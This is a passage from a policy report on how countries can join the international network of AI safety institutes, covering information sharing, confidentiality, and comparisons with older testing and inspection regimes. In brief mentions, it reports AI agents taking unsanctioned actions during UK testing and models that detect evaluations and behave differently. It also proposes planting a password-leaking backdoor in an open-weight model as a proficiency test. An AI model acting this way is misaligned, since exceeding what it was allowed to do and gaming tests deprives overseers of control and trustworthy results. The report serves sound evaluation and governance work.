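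| United Kingdom | UK AISI, with the company's consent | UK AISI can't test the model before release | UK AISI can publish its findings and advise the company |
| Japan | The institute, by agreement; suppliers also test what they sell to the government | The institute can't test the model, and a supplier may lose a contract | The government can decline to buy the system |

An institute can also pass its findings to a domestic regulator that already has powers over the users of AI. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, for example, has issued guidance on AI to the banks it licenses. The guidance isn't formally binding, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence. If an institute found that a model leaked customers' data, such a regulator could tell banks to stop using the model within days. It couldn't make the developer repair the model, and it couldn't stop hospitals or schools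 from using it.

Schwab and colleagues suggest that a country without such powers could use the EU's. The country would keep its own record of serious AI incidents, organized by the harm categories in the EU's code of practice, and share it with the AI Office, which could then question the developer or evaluate the model. This would give the country some influence over a company it can't regulate. But the AI Office would decide which cases to pursue, and it would probably prioritize risks in Europe.

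It therefore makes sense for a newcomer to leave a full testing law until later. The country can join the Network without one, and the law would achieve little until the country had people who could run a test and defend the result in court. An easier first step is to require tests of the AI systems the government buys, and to name a regulator that must respond when the institute reports a serious problem.

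### Three classes of information

Members of the Network also have to decide what to share with each other. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?*, proposes two questions about any information that would be useful to share. Is it proprietary or otherwise sensitive? If it leaked, could it advance AI capabilities or threaten national security? If both answers are no, the British and American institutes should share it. If either answer is yes, they should not share it through the Network for now, though they might share it with one trusted ally. Unclear cases need individual decisions.

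| Thurnherr's class | Example | Why it belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Testing software such as Inspect | It helps other institutes work faster and contains no company secrets |
| "Gray area" | Pre-release test results, shared after the model has gone on sale | They help members understand the latest models, but the details may harm relations with the developer |
| "High trust" | The same results, shared before the model goes on sale | A leak could help the developer's competitors or a hostile government |

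The same test report can therefore move from the third class to the second on the day of the launch. A partner that can't receive it in advance may get it a few weeks later, which is soon enough to study how models are improving but too late to ask the developer for a change before release.

Detailed test methods are also hard to classify as safe or unsafe to share. To find out whether a model can help build a weapon, testers may develop instructions that make it give its best answer. Another institute needs these instructions to repeat the test, but a criminal could use them on the same model. Thurnherr argues that even a forecast can be sensitive, because a criminal may learn from it which future model would be worth stealing.

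The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. Suppose that each of ten institutes has a 2% chance of leaking a file in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them leaks it is 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 18%. An eleventh institute with the same 2% chance would raise the total to about 20%, but one with a 20% chance would raise it to about 35%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why members might welcome a newcomer's work and still refuse to send it their files.

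A leak would also damage relations with developers, who may stop volunteering information if an institute shares their intellectual property too widely. An institute that can't compel them to share information has little protection against this. UK AISI could therefore lose access to a model because one partner was careless, while the partner's own government might lose nothing.

Thurnherr calls her framework provisional, and her ratings are judgments about broad categories that do not draw on data about actual leaks. She also assumed in March 2025 that the British and American institutes would have more direct access to information than other members. Since the access dispute of 2026, Britain has had reason to ask her two questions as a recipient as well as a sender.

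### What a recipient of sensitive results needs

The risks Thurnherr describes suggest that a country would need vetted staff, secure computers and a law that protects confidential documents in order to receive "high trust" information, though she doesn't list the necessary protections herself.

The law has to let the institute keep a partner's report confidential even if a journalist or a competing company requests it under freedom-of-information rules. It should penalise leaks by contractors and visiting academics as well as by officials. The government must also be able to promise that it won't pass the report to another ministry or country without the sender's consent. If a court or parliamentary committee could still demand the report, the government should tell the sender before accepting it.

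Article 78 of the EU's AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries if they have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. A country that hopes to receive the AI Office's unpublished findings should therefore start by negotiating such an agreement. It may also have to involve a regulator, because the article refers to regulatory authorities and a purely scientific institute might not count as one.

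Vetting is hardest for borrowed graders, because a background check may take longer than the job. A small institute could have two or three permanent employees with security clearance read the partner's files, and show the graders only answers from public models.

Even an institute that never handles a model's weights needs secure computers with encrypted storage, a record of who opened each file, and a way to remove access when someone leaves. If it uses a commercial language model to grade confidential transcripts, it sends them to another AI company, possibly a competitor of the one that built the model under test. To avoid this, the institute would need to run the grading model on its own machines.

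An institute that runs unreleased AI agents must also show that it can contain them. Developers have reason to ask for proof after UK AISI's July 2026 incident, which involved nineteen unsanctioned actions across ten test runs, according to Schwab and colleagues.

Most countries can start without these protections, because joint tests of open-weight models don't require them and Thurnherr would keep "high trust" information out of the Network by default. A new member needs them when it seeks a private arrangement with a company or another institute. Until then, ordinary office security and a written rule against passing on drafts would probably be enough for the first class and some of the second.

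### Whether companies tell enforcers less

Legal powers and secrecy may work against each other. A developer that expects help from an institute might show it an embarrassing test result. But if the same institute could impose a large fine, the company's lawyers would probably check every document and hand over only what the law required.

At least some Indian policymakers take seriously the concern that penalties discourage reporting. Under India's AI governance guidelines, reporting an incident to the national AI incident database carries no threat of a penalty. An advisory committee on AI in finance also recommended a "tolerant, good-faith approach" to encourage early disclosure. Schwab and colleagues found no other jurisdiction in their sample that had deliberately left out a penalty for this reason. India's choice shows that the concern is plausible, but there is no evidence yet that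 companies there report more.

Thurnherr's analysis gives some support to the case for legal powers. She expects companies that no longer trust an institute to withhold information from it unless the law compels them to share it. An institute without the power to punish companies can also fail to get access, as UK AISI found with Mythos 5.1.

A legal power works best when the institute knows what to ask for. The Commission can demand a company's report on cyber risks because it knows such a report should exist. It is less likely to ask about a strange behaviour that engineers noticed last week and haven't written down. An engineer who trusted the testers might mention it informally. A government would therefore like to have both the power to compel a minimum of information and the trust that may bring in information no one thought to request.

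The fairest test of the objection would be to compare what one developer told the AI Office and UK AISI about the same model, but no one has published such a comparison. It would need careful interpretation, because the two bodies ask different questions and UK AISI may see the model earlier.

The same problem could arise between members of the Network. If UK AISI sent the AI Office a confidential finding about an American model, the developer might fear that the Commission would use it to open a case. UK AISI would then have a reason to share less with the EU than with Japan, whose institute can't fine anyone. The EU could reduce this concern by promising to use a partner's finding as a reason to run its own test, not as evidence for a fine.

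Within one country, a government can reduce the conflict by giving testing and enforcement to separate bodies, as South Korea has done. The law should then state which findings the testers must report. If they must report everything, companies will treat them as part of the regulator, but with no duty to report, a dangerous result may never reach anyone who can act on it. A workable rule might require testers to report any serious danger to the public that the developer hasn't fixed within a set period, such as thirty days, and let them keep the rest confidential.

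## Admission rules in older testing and inspection regimes

The Network has no published rule for admitting a new country, and none that requires one member to rely on another's tests. Governments have written such rules in other fields, and some provide for mutual recognition, in which countries agree to accept each other's test results without repeating the tests. Mutual recognition could save AI institutes a lot of money, but they would first need a way to decide whose results to accept.

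The table compares four regimes. The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) covers the security of IT products. The Mutual Acceptance of Data system covers safety tests on chemicals and belongs to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the treaty that bans those weapons, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) monitors for nuclear explosions.

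| Regime | What a state must show before others rely on its tests | If it falls short | What a state without laboratories receives | States in each class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCRA | Two years as a member that only accepts certificates, then a supervised trial of its certification scheme | It can go on accepting certificates but can't issue them | Use of other members' certificates | 18 issue certificates and 18 only accept them (January 2026) |
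| Mutual Acceptance of Data | A government programme for inspecting laboratories that satisfies all members | It must accept others' data, but they don't have to accept its data | Safety data it can use without new tests | 37 OECD countries and 7 others take part fully (2020) |
| OPCW | A laboratory with good grades in three tests in a row | The OPCW can suspend the laboratory or withdraw its status | Full membership, with other countries' laboratories doing the analysis | 193 members, of which a small minority have a designated laboratory |
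| CTBTO | Nothing, if it only wants the data | It keeps its access to the data | All the monitoring data, and help with analysing them | 187 signatories, of which 178 have ratified (2024) |

### Issuing certificates and accepting them

A company that wants a Common Criteria certificate for a firewall hires a licensed laboratory to test the product against a published security standard. A national certification body then checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate, which all other members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) recognise, according to CCRA's *Common Criteria*. Members that run such a body are called "certificate authorising", while "certificate consuming" members only accept certificates. Ukraine joined as a consuming member in 2025 and can now recognise other members' certificates without retesting the products, Interfax-Ukraine (2025) reports.

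CCRA's *Time criteria required to transfer from a Certificate Consuming Participant* (2006) requires a country to spend at least two years as a consumer before it can apply to issue certificates. The members reasoned that a newcomer needs time to set up a scheme, run it and learn how the arrangement works. The applicant then goes through a "shadow certification", in which experts from existing members observe its certification body doing real work. Poland took about twice the minimum time, joining as a consumer in December 2018 and becoming an issuer in February 2023.

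Countries also give up issuing status. CCRA's *News and Events* records that the United Kingdom stopped issuing certificates in 2019. Its National Cyber Security Centre had found little demand from British developers and decided a national scheme was no longer a good use of its resources. New Zealand, which had run a joint scheme with Australia, gave up its issuing status in 2021 because Australia was doing most of the work. Both stayed on as consumers, and Britain said it would keep helping to write the security requirements that other countries test against.

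Britain's choice shows why a country's class shouldn't be used as a measure of its skill. Britain coordinates the Network but is classed only as a consumer of IT security certificates, along with Ethiopia and Bangladesh. Seven of the Network's other members issue certificates, and Kenya, which writes and grades AI tests, isn't on the CCRA's list. India isn't in the Network, but it has issued certificates since 2013 and until 2028 chairs the board that maintains the technical standard. An AI body that ranked its members would need to distinguish countries that can't run tests from those that have chosen to spend their money on something else.

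The exact number of members is uncertain. The CCRA's own list had 18 issuers and 18 consumers in January 2026. A few months later, an Indian ministry release in Asianet Newsable's *India to Chair Common Criteria Development Board from 2026 to 2028* (2026) gave 20 issuers and 18 consumers. More countries may have joined since then, because ICCC's *Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) New Member Signing Ceremony* announced a ceremony for 29 September 2026, without naming the new members.

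Even approved issuers accept each other's certificates only up to a limit. The Common Criteria have seven assurance levels, and the higher ones require deeper examination of the product. CCRA's *Certified Products* explains that general recognition covers only levels 1 and 2. It can extend to level 4 when the product follows a security profile written by an international technical community. If a product has a level 5 certificate but doesn't follow such a profile, other members treat it as level 2. A government that wants more assurance must make a separate arrangement or do more testing itself.

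### Assessing a government's inspectors

Suppose a laboratory in Malaysia tests whether a new pesticide kills fish. If it follows the OECD's guideline for that test and the OECD's rules on data quality, known as Good Laboratory Practice, a German regulator has to accept the data. The regulator can still decide that the pesticide is too dangerous to sell, because each country draws its own conclusions from the data.

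The German regulator can't inspect every laboratory in Malaysia, so it relies on Malaysian inspectors. The OECD system therefore assesses each government's inspection programme, and each government checks its own laboratories. A 1989 decision set out how governments recognise each other's inspections, and the system opened to countries outside the OECD in 1997, according to the OECD's *Chemical Safety and Biosafety Progress Report* (2021).

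A country outside the OECD begins with "provisional adherence". During this period it works with OECD members until they all find its inspection programme acceptable, as Modern Diplomacy's *Thailand joins OECD agreement on mutual acceptance of chemical safety data* (2020) explains. It must already accept data from the other participants, though they don't have to accept its data. This imbalance could last for years if the programme doesn't improve. The country still benefits at once, because its regulators no longer need to ask for tests that a laboratory abroad has already done.

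Seven countries outside the OECD had become full participants by 2020: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand. That is a small number after 23 years, perhaps because the assessment is demanding or because few other countries have enough chemical laboratories to make the effort worthwhile.

A country can also be a full participant without covering every type of product. According to the OECD, it only has to accept data on products that its own inspection programme covers. A government whose inspectors deal with pesticides but not medicines can therefore take part for pesticides and leave medicines for later.

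### Graded tests for chemical laboratories

When OPCW inspectors suspect that someone has used a nerve agent, they may send samples to laboratories outside the organisation. A wrong result could lead to a false accusation against a government or let a guilty one escape blame, so the OPCW tests and grades each laboratory.

It sends every participant samples that may contain any of a very large number of chemicals relevant to the treaty, and the laboratory must identify those present. Each sample comes with a "blank" and a control for comparison, according to slides by Atas on a Turkish government site. Laboratories combine several methods of analysis before they identify a chemical. A scientist at Dstl, the British defence laboratory, says in Wired-Gov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention* that staff have 15 days from opening the samples to report the result, and work weekends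 to meet the deadline.

The OPCW (2024) requires a laboratory seeking designation to have taken part in at least three of the last five tests and to have earned three A's, or two A's and a B, in its last three. The laboratory must then take at least one test a year to keep its status. If it does badly, the OPCW can suspend it or withdraw its designation, under rules restated in March (OPCW, 2026).

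By looking at three grades together, the OPCW can distinguish between laboratories that would look the same on a simple pass mark. Suppose one laboratory gets an A in 90% of tests and a B in the rest, while another gets A's and B's equally often. If a B were enough to pass, neither would ever fail a test. The actual rule requires at least two A's in three tests. If results are independent, a laboratory whose chance of an A is p meets that requirement with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is about 97% for the first laboratory and 50% for the second.

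The OPCW runs separate test programmes for environmental samples, such as soil, and biomedical samples, such as blood, and a laboratory can enter either or both (OPCW, 2025). The Dutch accreditation council has accredited the OPCW's own laboratory to organise the tests (OPCW, 2026).

A state can belong to the OPCW without a designated laboratory. Most of the organization's 193 members have none, but they still sit in its governing conference and receive its reports. Their chemists can enter the tests for practice, since the tests also serve to train laboratories and check national preparedness, according to Atas. Laboratories that earn designation also benefit from sharing methods and doing research together, as OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* describes.

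### Data for every member

The nuclear test ban has the most generous rule of the four. The 1996 treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations around the world, which detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and the air, and radioactive particles, and for 16 laboratories to analyse samples. The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, and every state party has the same right to all of it, raw or processed, even if it has no seismologists.

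The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty isn't in force, because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it haven't done so. Its preparatory commission already runs most of the monitoring network and shares the data with all states that have signed, including those without technical expertise. India, Pakistan and North Korea don't receive the data because they haven't signed.

Some members are less able than others to use the data, even though all have equal access to it. The centre in Vienna locates and describes events, but each state judges for itself whether an event was a nuclear explosion. A government without analysts would have thousands of recordings it couldn't interpret. Under the treaty, the centre therefore provides expert analysis on request, free of charge within reason. A poor country can ask whether a tremor near its border looked like an earthquake, but it depends on the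 centre's answer until it trains its own analysts.

### Rules that would work for AI

The OECD's chemical system is probably the best model for sharing AI results, because it doesn't need a pass mark. A Common Criteria certificate means that a product meets a standard. But most AI evaluations produce only a measurement, such as a 60% score with a margin of error, and the Network's members haven't agreed on what score would make a model safe. They could still agree to accept each other's measurements and let each government decide how to act on them.

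They would need something like Good Laboratory Practice first. The Network's July 2026 guidance covers part of this with its advice on logs, settings and quality checks, but nobody inspects institutes to see whether they follow it. A visiting team could pick a published result and ask the institute for the transcripts, the exact version of the code and the sample of grades that people had checked. If the institute couldn't find them, other members would have a good reason to repeat its tests. This check would work even if the institute had changed all its benchmarks since the last visit.

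A country that isn't ready could start by accepting results, as consumers do in IT security. Under the CCRA's rule, a consumer knows how long it must wait and what trial it then faces. This partly answers the objection that weaker members might never be able to move up if the Network had tiers of membership. The waiting period is probably too long for AI, because two years covers the Network's whole history. A few months of joint work followed by a supervised evaluation would serve the same purpose.

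The OPCW's tests would be harder to copy, but open-weight models make a version of them possible. An organiser could train one copy of such a model to leak passwords whenever it reads a certain phrase. It would then send an institute the altered copy and an untouched one, both unlabelled, and allow 15 days to identify the altered one. An institute that guessed would be right half the time and would have a one-in-eight chance of being right three times in a row, so the organiser should also ask it to describe the fault. Including the untouched copy would catch institutes that report faults in everything.

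This would test the skill that matters, finding a problem nobody has pointed out, without requiring any developer's consent. It would also let a country qualify in one field. An institute might be good at finding weak safeguards in Swahili but have no one who understands network attacks, and a single grade would hide both facts. A good result would still be limited evidence, because an organiser can plant only the kinds of faults it has thought of.

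However, grading could make members less likely to find and disclose mistakes. If the Network's first joint exercise had been graded, an examiner might have given Singapore a lower grade for its initial mathematics score, and the three institutes might never have compared logs and found the cause. An institute that could lose access to results over a bad grade would also have a reason to hide its mistakes. The Network would do better to use early tests for practice, as the OPCW partly does, and attach consequences only after members have had several attempts.

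The Network could safely apply the test ban's rule to results on public models, giving every member the full logs. Applying it to all results would be a mistake, because the transcript of a successful cyberattack by an AI agent could help someone repeat the attack, whereas a recording of a tremor doesn't help anyone build a bomb.

### Changing tests and missing models

The older regimes depend on tests that stay useful for years. A guideline for measuring harm to fish still works for a newly invented pesticide. The OPCW has to add chemicals to its samples, but an instrument that could identify sarin last year can still identify it today.

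An AI version of the OPCW's rule would have trouble keeping up with new models. The OPCW holds two environmental tests a year, so a laboratory needs at least a year to get from its first to its third. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, as UK AISI estimated, it would grow about sixfold over that year (2 to the power of 12/4.7). An institute could earn its first A on short hacking puzzles and find by the third test that such puzzles were no longer much use for evaluating the models on sale. The estimate may not hold for a whole year, and it covers only one field, but even half that growth would force the organiser to keep revising the test.

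Common Criteria certificates once had no expiry date. *Certificate validity* (2021), by the CCRA's technical board, the CCDB, explains that buyers could not tell whether a product was still suitable, because attackers learn new methods and people start using products in new settings. Since June 2019 the CCRA has moved certificates to an archive after five years. Certificates for AI models would have a similar problem. Models change much faster than every five years, so a certificate would have to name the exact version and lapse when the developer altered the model. A country that accepted the certificate would also need to know about the change, and only the developer could report it.

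The bigger difference is probably in how testers get things to test. Developers of IT products choose a laboratory and pay it, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria*, because a certificate lets them sell in every member country. Chemical companies commission safety tests because regulators won't approve a product without them. The OPCW sends out its own samples, and the CTBTO's stations can detect an explosion without the cooperation of the country that caused it. The developer of a closed AI model can refuse to let testers use it, and in most countries loses nothing by refusing.

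Mutual recognition could make this worse for a newcomer. If every member accepted the American institute's results, a developer would have less reason to let a tenth institute test the same model. Companies like mutual recognition mainly because it saves them from repeating tests. It still works in the chemical and IT systems because companies bring a steady flow of products and need laboratories to test them. In AI, a small country might gain the right to use foreign results but lose its best argument for access. It should therefore keep the right to run its own tests on matters the first institute didn't cover, such as its national language.

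Unlike a pesticide, an AI model may also react to being tested. Rost's point about models that detect an evaluation and behave differently matters for mutual recognition. Two institutes could follow the same protocol, keep perfect records and get the same reassuring result, yet both be wrong about how the model behaves in ordinary use, and inspecting their laboratories wouldn't reveal the error.

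### The nuclear comparison

Some writers on AI governance would borrow from the nuclear regimes anyway. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would grow out of the Network. He models it on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency would share the benefits of AI and monitor whether countries regulated their developers properly. Only states whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced AI chips.

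Belfield's argument rests on the physical infrastructure that AI needs. Training a frontier model takes huge data centres, which are expensive and easy to see, and chips that come from very few suppliers. Belfield notes that each of the sensitive goods under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. He thinks that if inspectors can track uranium, they should be able to track chips too.

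That is a good argument for a body that checks who is training large models. It is weaker for a body that has to judge what the models can do. Two models trained on the same number of chips may behave quite differently, so an inspector who has counted the chips in a data centre still doesn't know whether the model trained there will help someone attack a hospital.

Belfield's plan offers a solution to the supply problem. Governments would require developers to share their own test results, and later to let independent bodies such as the AI safety institutes test the models, perhaps with access to the weights. A company that refused could lose its access to advanced chips. But only governments that control the supply of chips or host the data centres could use that threat. Kenya could meet every condition for importing chips and still have no leverage over a developer in California. For such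 a country to benefit, the agency would have to share test access or results with its members, much as the test-ban organisation shares its data.

Belfield says his proposals would be much less compelling if more computing power stopped producing better models, or if developers could spread training across many smaller sites. Open-weight models are another difficulty, because running one takes far less hardware than training it, so chip controls come too late to keep its abilities from spreading. A country preparing for international work would be unwise to wait for such an agency, which Belfield expects could take years or decades to build. It could ask the Network's members much sooner for a supervised evaluation of an open-weight model, which would give them some evidence about whether to rely on the country's results.

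## Whether a country needs its own research programme first

A government that can't yet test AI models might decide to fund research for a few years before it approaches the Network. It may believe that the members won't admit a country without a research programme, or that such a country can't take part competently or will have no influence over how the members test models. A government could be right about one of these and wrong about another, so each belief needs its own evidence.

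A domestic research programme, which develops new evaluation methods, is different from an AI safety institute. An institute might run only tests that others wrote, and a country can fund good research at its universities without having an institute. It is much easier to find out whether a country has an institute than what research it funds, so the evidence from individual countries is partly indirect.

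### Admission to the Network

The case for research as a condition of entry would go like this:

1. The Network's founding text lists research first among the members' areas of common work.
2. A country without a research programme can't contribute to that research.
3. The members admit only countries that can contribute to every area of common work.
4. Therefore, the members won't admit a country without a research programme.

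The first premise is true, and the second is only slightly too strong, since one university team could contribute one study. The founding text doesn't support the third, because it calls for members to do research only "as appropriate". Shortly before the launch, Adan, Guest and Araujo wrote that the group had no formal procedure for deciding eligibility, and they saw it more as a gathering of different bodies than as a single body.

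The members could still apply an unwritten rule, so it is worth checking the argument against particular countries.

| Country | Institutions | Position in the Network | What the case suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | No dedicated AI safety institute or research centre in 2025 | Founding member, November 2024 | The members accepted a country without a dedicated research centre |
| Australia | A government department, and a new institute by 2026 | Founding member, November 2024 | A country can join before it has an institute |
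| India | An evaluation body by July 2026 | Not on the member list of July 2026 | Having an institute doesn't bring automatic membership |
| Germany | An evaluation body by July 2026 | No seat of its own; takes part through the EU | A country with an institute may have only indirect membership |
| China | Several state-backed organisations testing models by late 2024 | Outside | Research capacity is not enough |

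Kenya is the most informative case because it comes closest to an actual admission decision. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul Statement in May 2024, and Kenya did not. By the November meeting in San Francisco, according to Adan, Guest and Araujo, the organisers had added Kenya to the group, while Germany and Italy took part only through the EU. Because Kenya joined later, it is probably a better guide for future applicants than a country that was there from the start.

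Kenya had little of the institutional research base that, on this argument, a country needs first. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute or office, and that the continent had no dedicated research and policy centre on AI safety. Kenya must therefore have joined as what the founders call a "government mandated office".

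*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) refers to "Kenya's AI Safety Institute", even when describing its work in 2025. Sumaya Nur Adan and Joanna Wiaterek also co-wrote the African paper that found no such institute. The name may be a loose label for whichever office represents Kenya. The 2026 paper credits that office with a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, but found no public record of it having its own computing power. It is unclear when Kenya built this team, but if it did so after November 2024, it joined first and developed its capacity later.

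Kenya may have been an exception. The founders may have wanted an African member, and a European or Asian country with equally little research might not get the same welcome. If so, the founders cared more about something other than research. Kenya may also have had some relevant work at its universities, even without a dedicated centre. But a condition that a few university projects could satisfy would exclude very few countries, and it wouldn't justify waiting for a national programme.

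Kenya wasn't the only founder without an institute. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources attended the Vancouver meeting in July 2025 as a member, but an ITPro article on a 2026 agreement, *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*, still describes the Australian institute as newly created. Segun and colleagues list seven institutes that followed the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and none is Australian. The seven are in the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada. The list may be incomplete, because it also omits France, and the report on the July 2025 joint exercise refers to a "France AISI".

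Australia is a less useful example than Kenya for deciding whether a country needs research first. It had no institute, but its national science agency and universities had people who could test models. Its membership shows that a government can join before it creates an institute, but does not show that it can join without researchers.

The absence of India and Germany from the Network doesn't show that the members turned them down. In *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, Kore and Dhawan place both countries in a second wave of institutes that were still emerging in 2025, after the Network had formed. Their article wrongly dates the Network's launch to the Seoul summit, but Schwab and colleagues later recorded evaluation bodies in both countries. The Network has admitted nobody since its founding, so India may not have applied, or the members may not yet be considering applications.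 The reason isn't in the member lists. The members also planned to meet at India's AI summit in February 2026, so outright opposition to India seems unlikely.

Germany needs its own seat less because the European Commission's AI Office already represents the EU, but France has a separate seat, so EU membership alone doesn't rule out a German one. Germany's case is weak evidence on whether a country needs its own research programme first, because the EU already represented Germany before the country had its own institute.

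China is the clearest evidence that research doesn't guarantee a place. In late 2024 it had no official national AI safety institute, but Adan, Guest and Araujo describe a good deal of relevant work. The government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory had developed OpenCompass, a widely used evaluation platform, and a safety benchmark that covered help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank inside the industry ministry, evaluated models on a platform called Fangsheng. This work came close to a domestic research programme and probably exceeded what several founding members had.

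The obstacle they identify is political. They expected the United States and its allies to be reluctant to work closely with China, a rival, though the members had not announced this as a reason. They suggested including China as an associate member or inviting individual Chinese scientists and institutions as observers. China may not want to join either, particularly now that it hosts an AI organisation of its own.

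On this evidence, a government therefore has no reason to wait until it has a research programme before approaching the Network. The Network could still set a stricter standard for its eleventh member. It has moved closer to measurement science since 2024, and Adan, Guest and Araujo wanted any expansion to bring in countries that would contribute meaningfully. But a small team with something specific to offer could meet that stricter standard.

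### Competent participation

A government might accept all this and still worry that it would join and then be of no use. The argument would be:

1. To take part competently, a country must be able to choose suitable tests, carry out its share of the work and notice when a partner's result is wrong.
2. People can make good use of outside knowledge about testing only if they already have related knowledge of their own.
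3. Tests change so quickly that this knowledge soon goes out of date.
4. Only a research programme can keep it up to date.
5. Therefore, a country needs a research programme to take part competently.

The second premise comes from research on companies. In their 1990 article *Absorptive Capacity*, Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that a firm's absorptive capacity, meaning its ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and apply it, depends largely on what the firm already knows. On this view, a laboratory produces inventions and also staff who can understand other people's. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may later fail to see which outside discoveries matter, and may never catch up.

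Cohen and Levinthal studied American manufacturers, which, unlike a testing institute, sell products. Their explanation probably applies to government staff as well, because it is about how people learn.

The Network's guidance is hard to use without prior knowledge. NAAIMES asks evaluators to decide whether a benchmark measures the ability they care about, measures something related to it or only predicts a later outcome, but they have to work out for themselves which is true of a given benchmark. It also cautions that automatic grading can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. For example, an institute that wants to know whether a chatbot gives frightened patients good advice might automate the grading and end up checking whether each answer includes a hospital's telephone number. Someone who had never graded such answers by hand might not notice that the test no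 longer measured whether the advice was good.

Some evidence also suggests that cheap equipment can't replace expertise. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues looked at twelve AI evaluation projects concerning Africa. In one, researchers in Barcelona tested AI models on fetal ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries. The study needed only one consumer-grade graphics card. Ten African clinicians and researchers were co-authors for collecting the images, but no African institution designed the evaluation or did the analysis. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues conclude that hardware wasn't the barrier and that the African sites weren't in a position to supply the necessary mix of expertise, institutional capacity and authority. It isn't possible to tell from the published papers how much of this was due to missing skill and how much to the way the partners had divided the work.

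Premise 3 is probably true as well, at least for cybersecurity. Given UK AISI's estimate of how fast models are improving, staff who learned their methods two years ago may be using tests that no longer distinguish between models. But the same estimate is a reason not to wait. If the length of tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about 34-fold over two years. A government that spent those two years building a programme in isolation could easily prepare for the wrong tests. It would learn more by working with the members in the meantime.

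The weakest premise is that only research keeps knowledge up to date. Cohen and Levinthal thought a firm could build absorptive capacity through its manufacturing work and by sending staff for technical training, as well as through research. For an institute, the equivalents would be running tests that others have written and sending staff to work with a more experienced partner. ITPro reports that the agreement between Britain and Australia provides for staff exchanges.

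A ministry can take part competently without a laboratory of its own by drawing on outside experts, and Australia is the best example. According to Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, Australia ran its own tests in both of the 2025 joint exercises before it had an institute. Its Department of Industry, Science and Resources used researchers from five organisations: Data61, the Gradient Institute, Harmony Intelligence, Mileva Security Labs and the AI institute at the University of New South Wales.

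Kenya may have done something similar on a smaller scale. Seah and colleagues credit Stephanie Kasaon as a contributor to the July 2025 exercise, apparently in the Kenyan team. She gave her affiliation in Segun and colleagues' paper as AI Action Lab rather than a ministry.

Defenders of research programmes can fairly reply that these experts had to learn their skills somewhere. Australia could call on five organisations because it already had them. If its government had never paid for AI research, Data61 might have had no experts to offer. A ministry that hires experts may not need its own programme, but someone, at home or abroad, still has to train them.

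Cohen and Levinthal also doubted that firms could simply buy absorptive capacity, because outsiders don't know an organisation's particular needs. A consultant from London might spot a statistical error but not know which kinds of fraud worry the Kenyan police. When the contract ended, most of the knowledge the institute had paid for would leave with the consultant.

Original work can also be much smaller than a national programme. A South African team built SAfriSenti, a test of how well models recognise positive and negative opinions in local languages. The team had no external funding and used its universities' hardware and some rented computing. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, used about 20 hours of processing time on advanced chips to study how much speech data a system needs to transcribe Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues gave only these two of the twelve projects their highest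 rating for independence.

But SAfriSenti relied on volunteers to label its data, and Sunbird depended on a grant. Neither project documents computing power that would last beyond the project, which it would need to test the next generation of models. A research programme would keep somebody employed to compare each new model with the last one.

To take part competently, a country needs people with related knowledge. A research programme is probably the most reliable way to keep them up to date, but it isn't the only way, and it doesn't have to come first. This judgment is based on a few cases, because nobody has compared how well members with and without research programmes do the same work.

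### A few people who can judge other people's tests

A country probably needs at least a small team that can read a partner's report and decide how far to rely on it. The team doesn't have to invent evaluation methods or own graphics processors.

Suppose a partner reports that a new model gave safe answers to 92% of 500 questions in Swahili. Another AI model graded the answers and passed 460 of them. The small team asks for the transcripts and has Swahili speakers regrade 50 of the passed answers, chosen at random. They find that 10 of the 50 are unsafe. If the same proportion holds for all 460, about 92 of the passes are wrong, and the real figure is about 368 out of 500, or 74%.

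The team should also work out how uncertain its correction is. With 10 mistakes in a sample of 50, the true share of wrong passes could be between about 10% and 34% (at 95% confidence). The corrected safety score would be between about 61% and 83%, assuming the judge model was right about the 40 failures. Even the top of that range is well below the reported 92%, so the government should not repeat the partner's figure in its advice to the public.

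Two Swahili speakers and a statistician could do this in a few days, provided the partner shared its transcripts. NAAIMES mentions a more formal version, prediction-powered inference, which combines many machine grades with a few human ones. The team has to know that it needs such a technique, but doesn't have to have invented it.

It would check other reports against the Network's guidance in the same way. A person can learn from the guidance what to ask a partner, but usually needs some practical experience to tell a good answer from a bad one.

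The African group Qhala criticised HealthBench, a benchmark for medical AI, and proposed changes to it using public documents and without running any models. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues regard this as real intellectual independence, but they point out that Qhala couldn't put its alternatives into practice without computing and other resources that it didn't control. Similarly, a team that only judges tests can tell a partner that a score is unreliable, but it may not be able to produce a better one.

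Such a team would also lose its skills if it only read reports. Running an existing benchmark on an open-weight model every few months would make its members deal with current software, new ways of cheating and changes in the models' behaviour. This would be practice rather than research, because the team would be using someone else's test. It would also let the government check whether its staff were ready for a larger role before paying for one.

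### Influence over methods

Members that do good work on a joint exercise may still have little say in how it is designed. The argument that influence requires research seems to be the strongest of the three:

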